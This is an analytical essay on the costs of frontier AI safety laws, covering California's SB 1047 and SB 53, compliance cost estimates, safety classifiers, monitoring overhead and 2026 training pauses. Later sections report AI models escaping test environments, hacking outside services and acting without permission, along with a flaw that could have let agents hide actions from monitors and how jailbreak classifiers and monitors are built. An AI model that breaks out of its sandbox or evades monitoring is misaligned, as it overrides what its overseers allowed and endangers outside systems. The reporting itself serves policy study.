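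State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, test whether a model could cause a catastrophe, be able to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Penalties would have started at 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training and risen to 30% for repeat offences, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

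### The warnings and Wiener's replies

The broadest forecast came from Midha (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, he predicted on 19 June that most startups would "simply have to relocate" to other states or countries. He also expected legal risk to leave American open-source AI research "completely crushed". His main objection was to holding developers liable for what other people did with their models. He added that it was unclear whether costs such as researchers' salaries or earlier training runs counted toward the $100 million threshold.

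Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered on 1 July that the threshold excluded startups. He wrote that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, whereas his bill let only the state's Attorney General sue, and only if the developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But a catastrophe was not always required, because the committee's analysis lists an imminent risk to public safety as another ground for penalties. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, also reported Anthropic's objection that an earlier version let the state sue when no disaster had happened.

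Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter against the bill in June, and more than 140 founders signed it. Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) quotes the letter's warning that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". Y Combinator's most alarming claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This referred to a certificate of compliance that developers would have had to sign under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake would not qualify.

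In a letter of 2 August, a16z (2024) conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but argued that an executive who had to swear to a forecast of risks could never be sure which ones to include. That worry is more reasonable than the fear of being jailed for a wrong guess. Wiener then replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one, so neither objection applied to the bill that reached the governor.

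The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes IBM and Meta, made the most technical objection. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, it objected to "technically infeasible requirements". The statement is undated, but From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, cited it before 10 July 2024. One of the requirements the Alliance called infeasible was the shutdown duty. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's learned parameters for anyone to download and run, and cannot then switch off the copies. Y Combinator likewise warned that the shutdown and testing duties could amount to a ban on open-source AI.

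Wiener said that the duty applied only to models in the developer's control and that he had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". a16z argued that the amended text exempted only modified copies outside the developer's control, not the original model. The requirement was feasible on Wiener's reading, but on a16z's the AI Alliance's claim was correct for any open-weight model large enough to be covered, because developers cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Legislators could have settled the matter with one clearer sentence, without abandoning the bill.

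The AI Alliance also criticized an exemption from some of the bill's duties. To qualify, a developer had to establish before training that the model would have no hazardous capability, including any that outside experts could add later by training it further. The AI Alliance called this "nearly impossible", which seems fair, since developers often discover what a model can do only after building it.

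The last major warning was also the vaguest. On 21 August, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that his bill would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but did not say which requirement would drive them out. It also repeated a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Wiener answered the same day that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He slightly exaggerated, because OpenAI did object to state officials enforcing the safety plans, though it did not object to what the plans would cost.

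### What a company would have gained by leaving

Y Combinator's prediction of an exodus assumed that companies outside California would escape the bill. Wiener said they would not, because it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. To avoid the bill, a company would have had to give up its customers in California as well as its offices there.

a16z replied that the text never mentioned doing business in California and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. It also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, which is easier to believe of a law that reaches companies elsewhere. No court ever had to decide. But the forecast of relocation depended on this legal question, and most of the people who repeated the forecast did not discuss it.

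Both sides also cited precedents. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator that technology companies had predicted the same exodus before California passed its privacy law in 2018, and added, "That did not happen." a16z pointed to Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had moved their headquarters to Texas, and to the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023. None of this shows that a technology law caused anyone to leave. For Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a16z cites a news report whose headline gives lower costs and recruitment as the reasons for the move.

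a16z had better evidence that companies might withhold products. Apple and Meta had recently said that they would hold back some AI features and models from the EU because of its regulations. The precedent is imperfect, since Apple's complaint concerned a law on the power of large technology companies, not AI safety. Still, withholding a product is much easier than moving a research laboratory, so Lofgren's warning about releases was more plausible than OpenAI's about engineers.

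### Startups and the size threshold

a16z argued that SB 1047 would soon cover many startups, but some of its numbers did not support this. It counted three models above a limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. That limit applied only to a developer who used this much computing to fine-tune, or further train, a model that the bill already covered. The three models on a16z's list were not fine-tuned versions of covered models. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached the main threshold of 10²⁶.

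a16z also cited startups that had raised more than $100 million, although the bill's threshold was the cost of a single model. A startup that raised $150 million and spent $30 million on each of five models would not have had a covered model.

a16z's comparison with the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than today's phones, confused a computer's speed with the total number of operations it performs. By a16z's own figure, an iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations a second, so it would need about 200,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

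Fixed thresholds do go out of date. a16z reported that the computing used for training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the successor to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would pass 10²⁶ within a year. But the $100 million condition would have exempted many smaller developers, because it did not fall as computing became cheaper.

Wiener's answer that startups were exempt did not address the bill's indirect effects on them. Many startups build on open-weight models that larger companies release for free. Meta argued that developers would release fewer of these models if they feared being held responsible for everything other people did with them. A startup could therefore lose a free model even if it did not have to comply with the bill. Neither side estimated how likely this was or what it would cost.

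### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main complaint, almost the opposite of a16z's, was that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of how a model was used. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, but the passages the committee quotes contain nothing about companies leaving the state. The veto is therefore poor evidence that he believed the predictions of an exodus.

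The veto also means that most of these claims cannot be tested. No developer had to hire an auditor, build a shutdown system or risk a penalty under SB 1047. OpenAI predicted that people would leave California if the bill became law, so their staying after the veto does not test that prediction.

One forecast did have a date. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill became law, open models from abroad, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill never became law, so this forecast is untested too. Three of the six best open models in the ranking he used already came from China, so even if the bill had become law, a Chinese lead a year later might have had nothing to do with it.

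### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate these models, and Wiener based SB 53 on some of their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Like SB 1047, it sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but it has two tiers.

Every company above that threshold must publish a short report with each new model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. It must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and must not punish safety staff who report dangers. A company that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a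 model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it handles catastrophic risks and then to do what it said, but it doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown duty, ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, compulsory audits and new state board. It also leaves out the requirement for data centres to check whether customers were training a covered model.

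Legislators weakened SB 53 further while it was before them, and the committee describes these changes as a response to "opposition concerns":

- They removed a duty to have independent audits from 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- They limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

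Under SB 53, a company whose model is stolen has to report the theft as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. This narrow definition keeps reporting costs low, but the state may not learn of a theft until it is too late to prevent the harm.

SB 53's penalties are also much smaller. For a model that used $100 million worth of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

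### What developers did

Companies had 94 days between the signing of SB 53 and its start date. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) appeared on 19 December, 13 days before the deadline. The company said much of its new framework came from practices it had followed for years, including a safety policy dating from 2023. It described the law's requirements as "achievable" and already common among responsible developers.

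Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, so it had a reason to make compliance look easy, but an outside analyst, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, agreed. She said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies covered by the law were "basically already doing these things". Companies still had to settle some difficult questions, such as how to protect trade secrets in documents they had to publish. The law lets them redact sensitive passages if they explain why.

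Anthropic also kept its older safety policy as a separate, voluntary document. This is a sensible precaution, since the company can now be fined for breaking its published framework. But the risk of fines also gives developers a reason to limit their frameworks to promises they are confident they can keep, and to put more ambitious ones elsewhere.

The first public dispute about such a promise came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group said the framework required safeguards in case such a model acted against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it had complied with SB 53. It replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long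 periods, and that it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could.

The disagreement was about the meaning of a document OpenAI had written. If a company can settle such a dispute by choosing a convenient reading, complying with its framework will cost it very little. California's Attorney General can challenge that reading in court, but there seems to have been no public enforcement action under SB 53. No company seems to have published its compliance costs either.

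There is also no sign that a covered developer has left California or withheld a model because of SB 53. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 over concern that it could find thousands of weaknesses in widely used software. In June the federal government blocked foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS. Cases like these should not be counted as evidence against state regulation.

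The table compares the 2024 claims with what became of each provision.

| Provision | Claim in 2024 | Fate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | impossible for open-weight models (AI Alliance) | not in SB 53 | untested |
| Certificate under penalty of perjury | jail for failing to foresee misuse (Y Combinator) | criminal penalty removed in August 2024 | untested, but it misdescribed perjury |
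| Outside audits | costly, with no agreed way to measure safety (a16z) | not in SB 53 | untested |
| Liability and large penalties | most startups would relocate (Midha) | maximum of $1 million | untested |
| Written safety plan with yearly reviews | expensive, especially for startups (a16z) | kept for companies with over $500 million in revenue | untested for startups, no published costs for large companies |
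| Rules that apply before a product is on sale | developers might leave (a16z) | partly kept, through the rules on internal use | no known departures, too high so far |
| The bill as a whole | engineers and entrepreneurs would leave (OpenAI) | vetoed | untested |

Only one claim gets a score, and that score is provisional. a16z argued that the risk of losing developers was "particularly acute" because SB 1047 regulated them even if they never sold a model. SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, and no developer is known to have left California because of it. But its duty for those models is much lighter than anything in SB 1047, and a16z described only a risk.

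### Exaggerated warnings or successful ones

Supporters of regulation can argue that the warnings were exaggerated. Several were wrong from the start. The jail claim misrepresented perjury law, a16z's count of models used the wrong threshold, and the warnings about relocation mostly ignored the possibility that the bill would still apply to a company that moved to Texas. California then passed SB 53, which covered the same companies, and they complied without apparent trouble.

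Opponents can answer that their warnings kept the costly requirements out of law. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" had become law. None of the newer bills it examined from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains a shutdown requirement. If the costly requirements were dropped, the lack of disruption after SB 53 does not show that they would have been cheap. The American carmakers' warnings about 1975 are hard to judge for the same reason.

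The second argument is stronger on cost. SB 53 covers few companies and mostly requires what was already existing practice, so its incremental cost was bound to be low. That low cost is almost no evidence of how much annual audits or penalties worth 30% of a model's computing bill would have cost companies. But the removal of those provisions does not show that the warnings were accurate.

Wiener told OpenAI that SB 1047 asked large developers "to do what they've already committed to doing", namely test their models. This was a fair description of the testing requirement, since the companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House, but he left out the audits, the shutdown system and the penalties, the provisions most likely to cost money. His office later made the same argument for SB 53, saying that the bill wrote developers' voluntary commitments into law, and the argument fits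 that bill much better.

The low cost of SB 53 may not last. Anthropic argues that the law will stop companies from quietly dropping their safety practices as competition grows. If so, a company that would have halved its safety testing in 2028, for example, will have to keep paying for all of it, and the half it would have cut will become a cost of the law. The first year's compliance costs would not include this expense.

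### Changed positions and the next tests

Anthropic's position changed the most. In June 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was too early for the kind of regulation in SB 1047 (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). By late August he had told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 the company endorsed SB 53 and called for a similar federal law. Trade associations changed their positions less. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed SB 53 in September 2025, and three other associations wanted further changes, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments.

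By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all made voluntary agreements to let a federal body test models before release. Requirements for outside testing have been much harder to pass, and legislators removed one from New York's RAISE Act after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties are similar to SB 53's, but developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days, and repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million. Large developers will also have to register with the state and pay fees towards the cost of running the programme. Those fees should provide one of the first public figures for what a frontier AI law costs the companies it covers, though they will not include the companies' own staff time.

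Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS listed as approved by June 2026, will test the warnings about audits better because it makes outside evaluation compulsory. If developers cannot find qualified evaluators, or if evaluators refuse the work for fear of lawsuits, as happened with OSHA's power-press rule, a16z's 2024 complaint about audits will look much stronger.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would instead have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified companies some protection in court. Such a scheme would show whether developers will pay for outside checks in exchange for that protection.

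By 1 January 2027, California's technology department must recommend whether to change the definition of a covered developer, and the state's emergency office must begin publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents. The definition matters for a16z's 2024 warning about startups because the lower tier of SB 53 has no minimum revenue or training cost. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. For now, they would only have to produce the short report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which is a far smaller burden than a16z predicted.

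## What safety work costs the largest AI developers

The largest AI developers seem to have published no figures for what safety laws cost them. Outsiders, mostly people who favour regulation, have made a few advance estimates of the cost of testing and paperwork, which is tiny compared with the cost of building a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have released figures on particular safety measures, covering computing power, security and delay. These can cost far more than testing and paperwork, and the outside estimates mostly leave them out.

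### An estimate of 0.07% to 1.34%

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated the cost of making one model comply with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft AI Act. The article required technical documentation, a quality management system and evaluations involving independent experts. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, chose Article 28b because it was the strictest text then under negotiation.

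| Training operations | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality system | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €362,500 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1.99 billion | 0.07% |

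For internal evaluation, the calculation adds the cost of five employees working for three months on the smallest model. Three are operations and legal staff paid €200,000 a year, and two are researchers paid €424,906, the highest salary The Future Society found in an Anthropic job advertisement. Each tenfold increase in the number of computing operations used to train a model lengthens the work by a third.

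Outside evaluators work ten days a month at $3,000 a day, for one month on most models and three months on the largest. The developer also pays €30,000 in fixed fees and assigns the equivalent of one and a half employees to help. A model that fails must repeat the process. The Future Society put the chance of failure at 10% for the smallest models and 90% for the largest.

The share falls from 1.34% to 0.07% because the investment grows 33-fold between the first and last rows, while the compliance cost grows only 1.7-fold. The investment figure is high because it counts the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. If four models shared the hardware, the 0.07% share would rise to about 0.26%, which is still very small.

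The estimate that compliance takes 1.34% of investment is less reliable, because about two-thirds of the €61 million investment is a year of staff costs. The Future Society set those costs at half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll and used the same figure for every size of model. A developer that trained the same model with a €5 million payroll would spend more than 3% of its investment on compliance.

The flat €360,000 comes mostly from the 2021 Commission study's highest set-up cost for a quality management system, and the Center for Data Innovation's €400,000 appears to come from the same figure. The study based that figure on what one expert at Philips said about medical devices, so a supporter and a critic of the Act both appear to have relied on the same source.

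The Future Society called the costs "negligible" and recommended stricter binding rules than those under negotiation. It used high estimates for the costs it included, basing them on San Francisco salaries and assuming that many models would fail, but it left out three costs that could be much larger.

The calculation leaves out the cost of delay. If a model would earn €20 million a month, and rivals will overtake it on the same date whenever it launches, the developer loses €20 million by waiting a month for evaluators. That is about 14 times the whole compliance bill for the largest model. If the evaluators can work while the developer is still refining the model, the wait may cost nothing. The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed to run safeguards after release, and security, even though Article 28b required an appropriate level of security throughout a model's life.

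### Three more employees

In early 2025, Miles Brundage estimated in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a large company would need at most one extra programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to meet the draft's rules for the most advanced models. He allowed that the number might be higher, but "certainly not several dozen". At The Future Society's salaries, the three would cost about €825,000 a year.

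His estimate assumed that the company was already taking reasonable steps to assess and reduce major risks. It therefore covers only added costs and is little help in working out what the safety work itself costs.

Brundage thought one provision was unworkable. For the highest levels of risk, Measure 10.4 set a target for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities in a test. Companies were to spend, on average, 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on their largest project outside safety. If 200 engineers were building a company's next flagship model, another 150 would have had to work on elicitation. Brundage wrote that companies would need to nearly double their engineering staff or drastically cut their other work. He suspected the drafters had assumed a company's largest project would be fairly small, and he advised them to scrap the target.

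The draft therefore required either three extra people or well over a hundred, depending on whether one line stayed in. An estimate for a whole law can easily fail to show how much of the total comes from a single clause.

Another target might also have been expensive for some companies. Large developers had a target of spending 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research, while the target was zero for small companies and those that release only open-source models. Brundage objected to this gap but did not question the 10%. In a company with 500 researchers, 10% is the work of 50 people, so his estimate of three holds only if the company is already close to the target.

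Some evidence suggests that the largest developers already produced most of the documents. Brundage wrote that their system cards, the reports they publish with new models, covered a large fraction of the Code's topics. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) quotes a passage of California's SB 53 that calls publishing a safety framework "an industry best practice" among major developers but adds that not every developer reports enough. Neither source measures how much safety work the documents are based on.

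Brundage worried more about wasted effort than about the total cost. He argued that if officials made companies rewrite their system cards in a slightly different format, employees would come to see safety as paperwork and have less time to address the risks themselves. He proposed letting companies submit their public documents and add only what was missing.

### Outside audits

The Future Society had no market prices for outside evaluation, because academics and non-profits were doing most of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Such an audit would probably cost more than evaluating a single model, for which The Future Society allowed between €101,000 and €410,000.

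The largest developers could probably afford safety work even if audits cost them $5 million a year. That would be about 0.25% of the €2 billion investment in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

For the most demanding audits, feasibility may be a bigger obstacle than price. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit. At higher levels, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. The first level matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally possible. If a law demanded a third-level audit today, a company could fairly call it infeasible and cite advocates of auditing to support that claim.

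The cost would also depend on how often auditors had to return. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. A company that releases six models a year could need far more auditing than one that releases two. American listed companies badly underestimated audit fees when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect, even though they had a much more established audit industry than AI developers have.

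### The falling cost of safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that screens conversations between users and an AI system and blocks dangerous ones. It uses computing power on every conversation, so its cost grows with the number of users. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic built classifiers to stop them on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons.

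The first published version of the classifiers, in early 2025, raised computing costs by an estimated 23.7%. Its developers made the estimate by sampling 1,000 real exchanges from Claude.ai and calculating how much text the classifiers would have had to process (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). This version also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing power its safety classifiers needed. The old classifiers checked a user's question and the model's answer separately, so an attacker could ask for dangerous chemicals under innocent names. Anthropic first built a classifier that checked both together, which caught more attacks but used 50% more computing power.

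They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which screened every exchange and passed on only about 10%. Together with other improvements, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one, so screening 100 exchanges cost as much as 33 runs of the large classifier, which itself ran only 10 times. The small classifier therefore made up about 77% of the remaining cost (33 out of 43).

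The last step was to replace the small classifier with a probe. A probe is a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it writes, so it needs no second model. In one example from the paper, a probe takes about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe screened all traffic and forwarded 5.5% of it.

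| System | Computing cost relative to the older system | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100% | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1% of computing costs. Within a year, a forecast of the cost of requiring such classifiers based on the 2025 figure would have been more than 20 times too high. No law required Anthropic to reduce the overhead, but the company had an obvious commercial reason to save computing power.

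The 1% figure applies to Claude Opus 4.0, and the same classifiers would probably add a larger share to the cost of running a cheaper model. The figure covers only a few subjects, and Anthropic measured it itself. The company advertises an 87% fall in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the fall is only about a third when measured against the researchers' rebuilt version of the older system.

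### Monitoring what AI agents do

Newer safeguards have raised the cost again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The monitoring is designed to detect a model that breaks into other computers, steals data or tries to disable its safeguards. It limits costs with the same design as Anthropic's classifiers. Detectors that use little compute check every token and send anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning.

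OpenAI first required this monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. In August 2026 it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to *Exstill* (2026), the company has also applied monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools and calls the computing cost significant.

If a hypothetical developer spent €500 million a year on running models and monitored all of it with the same proportional overhead as OpenAI, the monitoring would cost €100 million a year. That is about 70 times The Future Society's total for its largest model. OpenAI says the overhead varies greatly between tasks, but the example suggests that the 2023 estimate missed the main expense.

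OpenAI adopted the monitoring without a law requiring it. If a law later required the same monitoring, OpenAI would already have it in place, but a rival that had never built it would face a new cost.

### Whether AI can do the compliance work

Some of these costs may fall as AI improves. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, by two writers who generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, notes that much of the work AI laws require is done on a computer, including running tests, writing reports, watching for incidents and following changes in the law. If AI agents learn to do these tasks cheaply, complying with the same rules will cost less each year, and a forecast based on today's salaries will be too high.

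A law may still take effect before the tools are ready, as happened when the EPA counted on biofuel technology that arrived late. *Automated Compliance* therefore proposes that some laws take effect only once compliance can be automated cheaply. In its example, a law would fine anyone who exported certain dangerous models without permission. The law would take effect a month after the US Commerce Secretary found that an automated test could identify those models for at most $10,000 each, with error rates of no more than 1%.

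Even that error rate could cause trouble, because if 10 out of 1,000 models were covered, the test would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about ten more. A more serious risk, which the paper acknowledges, is that dangerous abilities might arrive before the test does, so the law would not yet be in effect when it was needed. Officials would also have to make their own advance estimate of what the tools would save real companies.

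Automation would help most with costs that are already small for the largest developers. Internal evaluation and documentation make up 88% of The Future Society's total for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and AI could probably do much of both. AI could not shorten a compulsory six-month wait, guard a data centre, or replace human testers where a rule requires them. OpenAI's monitoring still adds 20% even though it is already automated, because the cost comes from computing power.

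AI agents already carry out some safety work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their own restricted environments, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws. But two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not checked the fixes. Counting on automation to replace outside reviewers soon would be risky.

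### Pausing while rivals continue

A stricter rule might require a developer to stop training until its safeguards were adequate. Companies object that no developer can pause while its rivals continue. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it withdrew the promise in February 2026. It justified the decision by describing what would happen if one developer stopped to add safety measures while others went ahead. Yet that summer both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training.

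Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 acted without permission in a British government test. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

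| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | two weeks |
| OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August |
| Anthropic | higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| Anthropic | outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | no end date given |
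| OpenAI | training and evaluation of its most capable models | about 11 days, until 1 October |

The last pause followed a separate incident in September, when a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. The 11-day figure comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) and implies that the pause began around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, so either OpenAI waited more than two weeks to pause training or one of the dates is wrong.

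Much of the companies' work continued. OpenAI carried on with smaller training runs, other research and its customer products during the summer. Anthropic stopped its own tests of unreleased models only briefly, and most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, according to OODA Loop.

Anthropic's pause on outside tests complicates the argument for making such tests compulsory. In the three cases it disclosed in July, the models had reached the internet because an outside evaluator had set up the test environment incorrectly. A model that can hack has to be tested in a secure environment, and The Future Society's €30,000 in fixed fees would hardly pay for one. A law requiring outside tests before every release would also have to specify what happens if the tests become unsafe.

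### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, which could cost the company some business. It does not seem to have reported losing revenue or customers because of a pause.

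Anthropic's largest visible expense was staff. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). At The Future Society's salary figures, 150 people would cost between €30 million and €64 million a year, not counting the value of the features they would have built. But Gizmodo dates the move to early April, before the July disclosures, so it should not count as a cost of the summer pause. The move was part of a wider effort to improve security, a kind of spending that The Future Society left out.

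These pauses disprove the claim that a leading developer cannot stop any training unless all its rivals stop too, but they do not show that a company could sustain a complete or long pause. The companies chose what to halt and when it was safe to resume, so they could protect the work they valued most. OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some training in the same summer, which may have reduced the competitive risk to each.

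The cost of a pause would probably grow faster than its length. Suppose a developer owns €2 billion of hardware that lasts four years. Leaving it all idle would waste about €19 million over two weeks and €250 million over six months, which is 13 times as much for a pause 13 times as long. The loss of customers might grow much faster than that. A developer may lose no customers in two weeks if no rival launches a better model, but in six months it could fall a whole product generation behind.

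A compulsory pause would cost a developer more than a voluntary one of the same length if officials stopped work that the company would have continued. It might cost less if it bound every competitor, because no rival would get ahead. Anthropic now says that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", which is consistent with its decision to drop the promise to pause alone. Under such a mechanism, the cost of a pause would depend on whether governments can check that everyone else has stopped.

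## How to test a claim before the rule applies

Legislators have to vote on a rule before anyone can observe what it costs, and the largest AI developers have published few figures that would help them. An analyst can still test an industry claim by stating it precisely enough to be proved wrong, then checking its parts against evidence the industry does not control.

In an invented example, a state bill would become law on 1 July 2027 and require every AI developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor each year. The first audit would be due within 18 months. A trade association says that the audits would cost $50 million per developer and that companies need three years to prepare. The bill's sponsor says that they would cost $1 million and that 18 months is plenty.

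Real warnings are often less specific. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Illinois legislators in May 2026 that the audits in SB 315 were "an impossible compliance burden" because no recognised standards or certified auditors existed, but it gave no cost figure.

### Turning the claim into a prediction

The $50 million might cover only the auditor's fee, or it might include staff time and sales lost to delayed launches. It might be the first year's bill or every year's. The analyst asks the association which it means and writes the answer in a form that later evidence could contradict:

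- In each of the first three years, covered developers will spend an average of $50 million more on audit fees, staff time and secure access than they would have spent without the law.
- Most developers that start looking for an auditor by 1 October 2027 will not have a finished audit before 1 July 2030.

By the 25% test, the cost prediction is accurate if the average turns out to be between $37.5 million and $62.5 million. The sponsor's $1 million figure should be tested the same way.

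The prediction also has to specify the kind of audit. Otherwise, the association could estimate the cost of one of the most demanding levels that Brundage and colleagues describe when the bill requires less. The Illinois requirement, for example, is fairly narrow. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an outsider from 2028 to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls.

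NetChoice was right that standards were missing. Brundage and colleagues agree that no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. But that doesn't make the Illinois audit impossible, because accountants already have general standards for checking non-financial claims, and *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audit as a check on whether companies follow their own frameworks. NetChoice's evidence better supports a prediction that the first audits will be inconsistent and hard to compare.

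### Asking for the numbers and the task list

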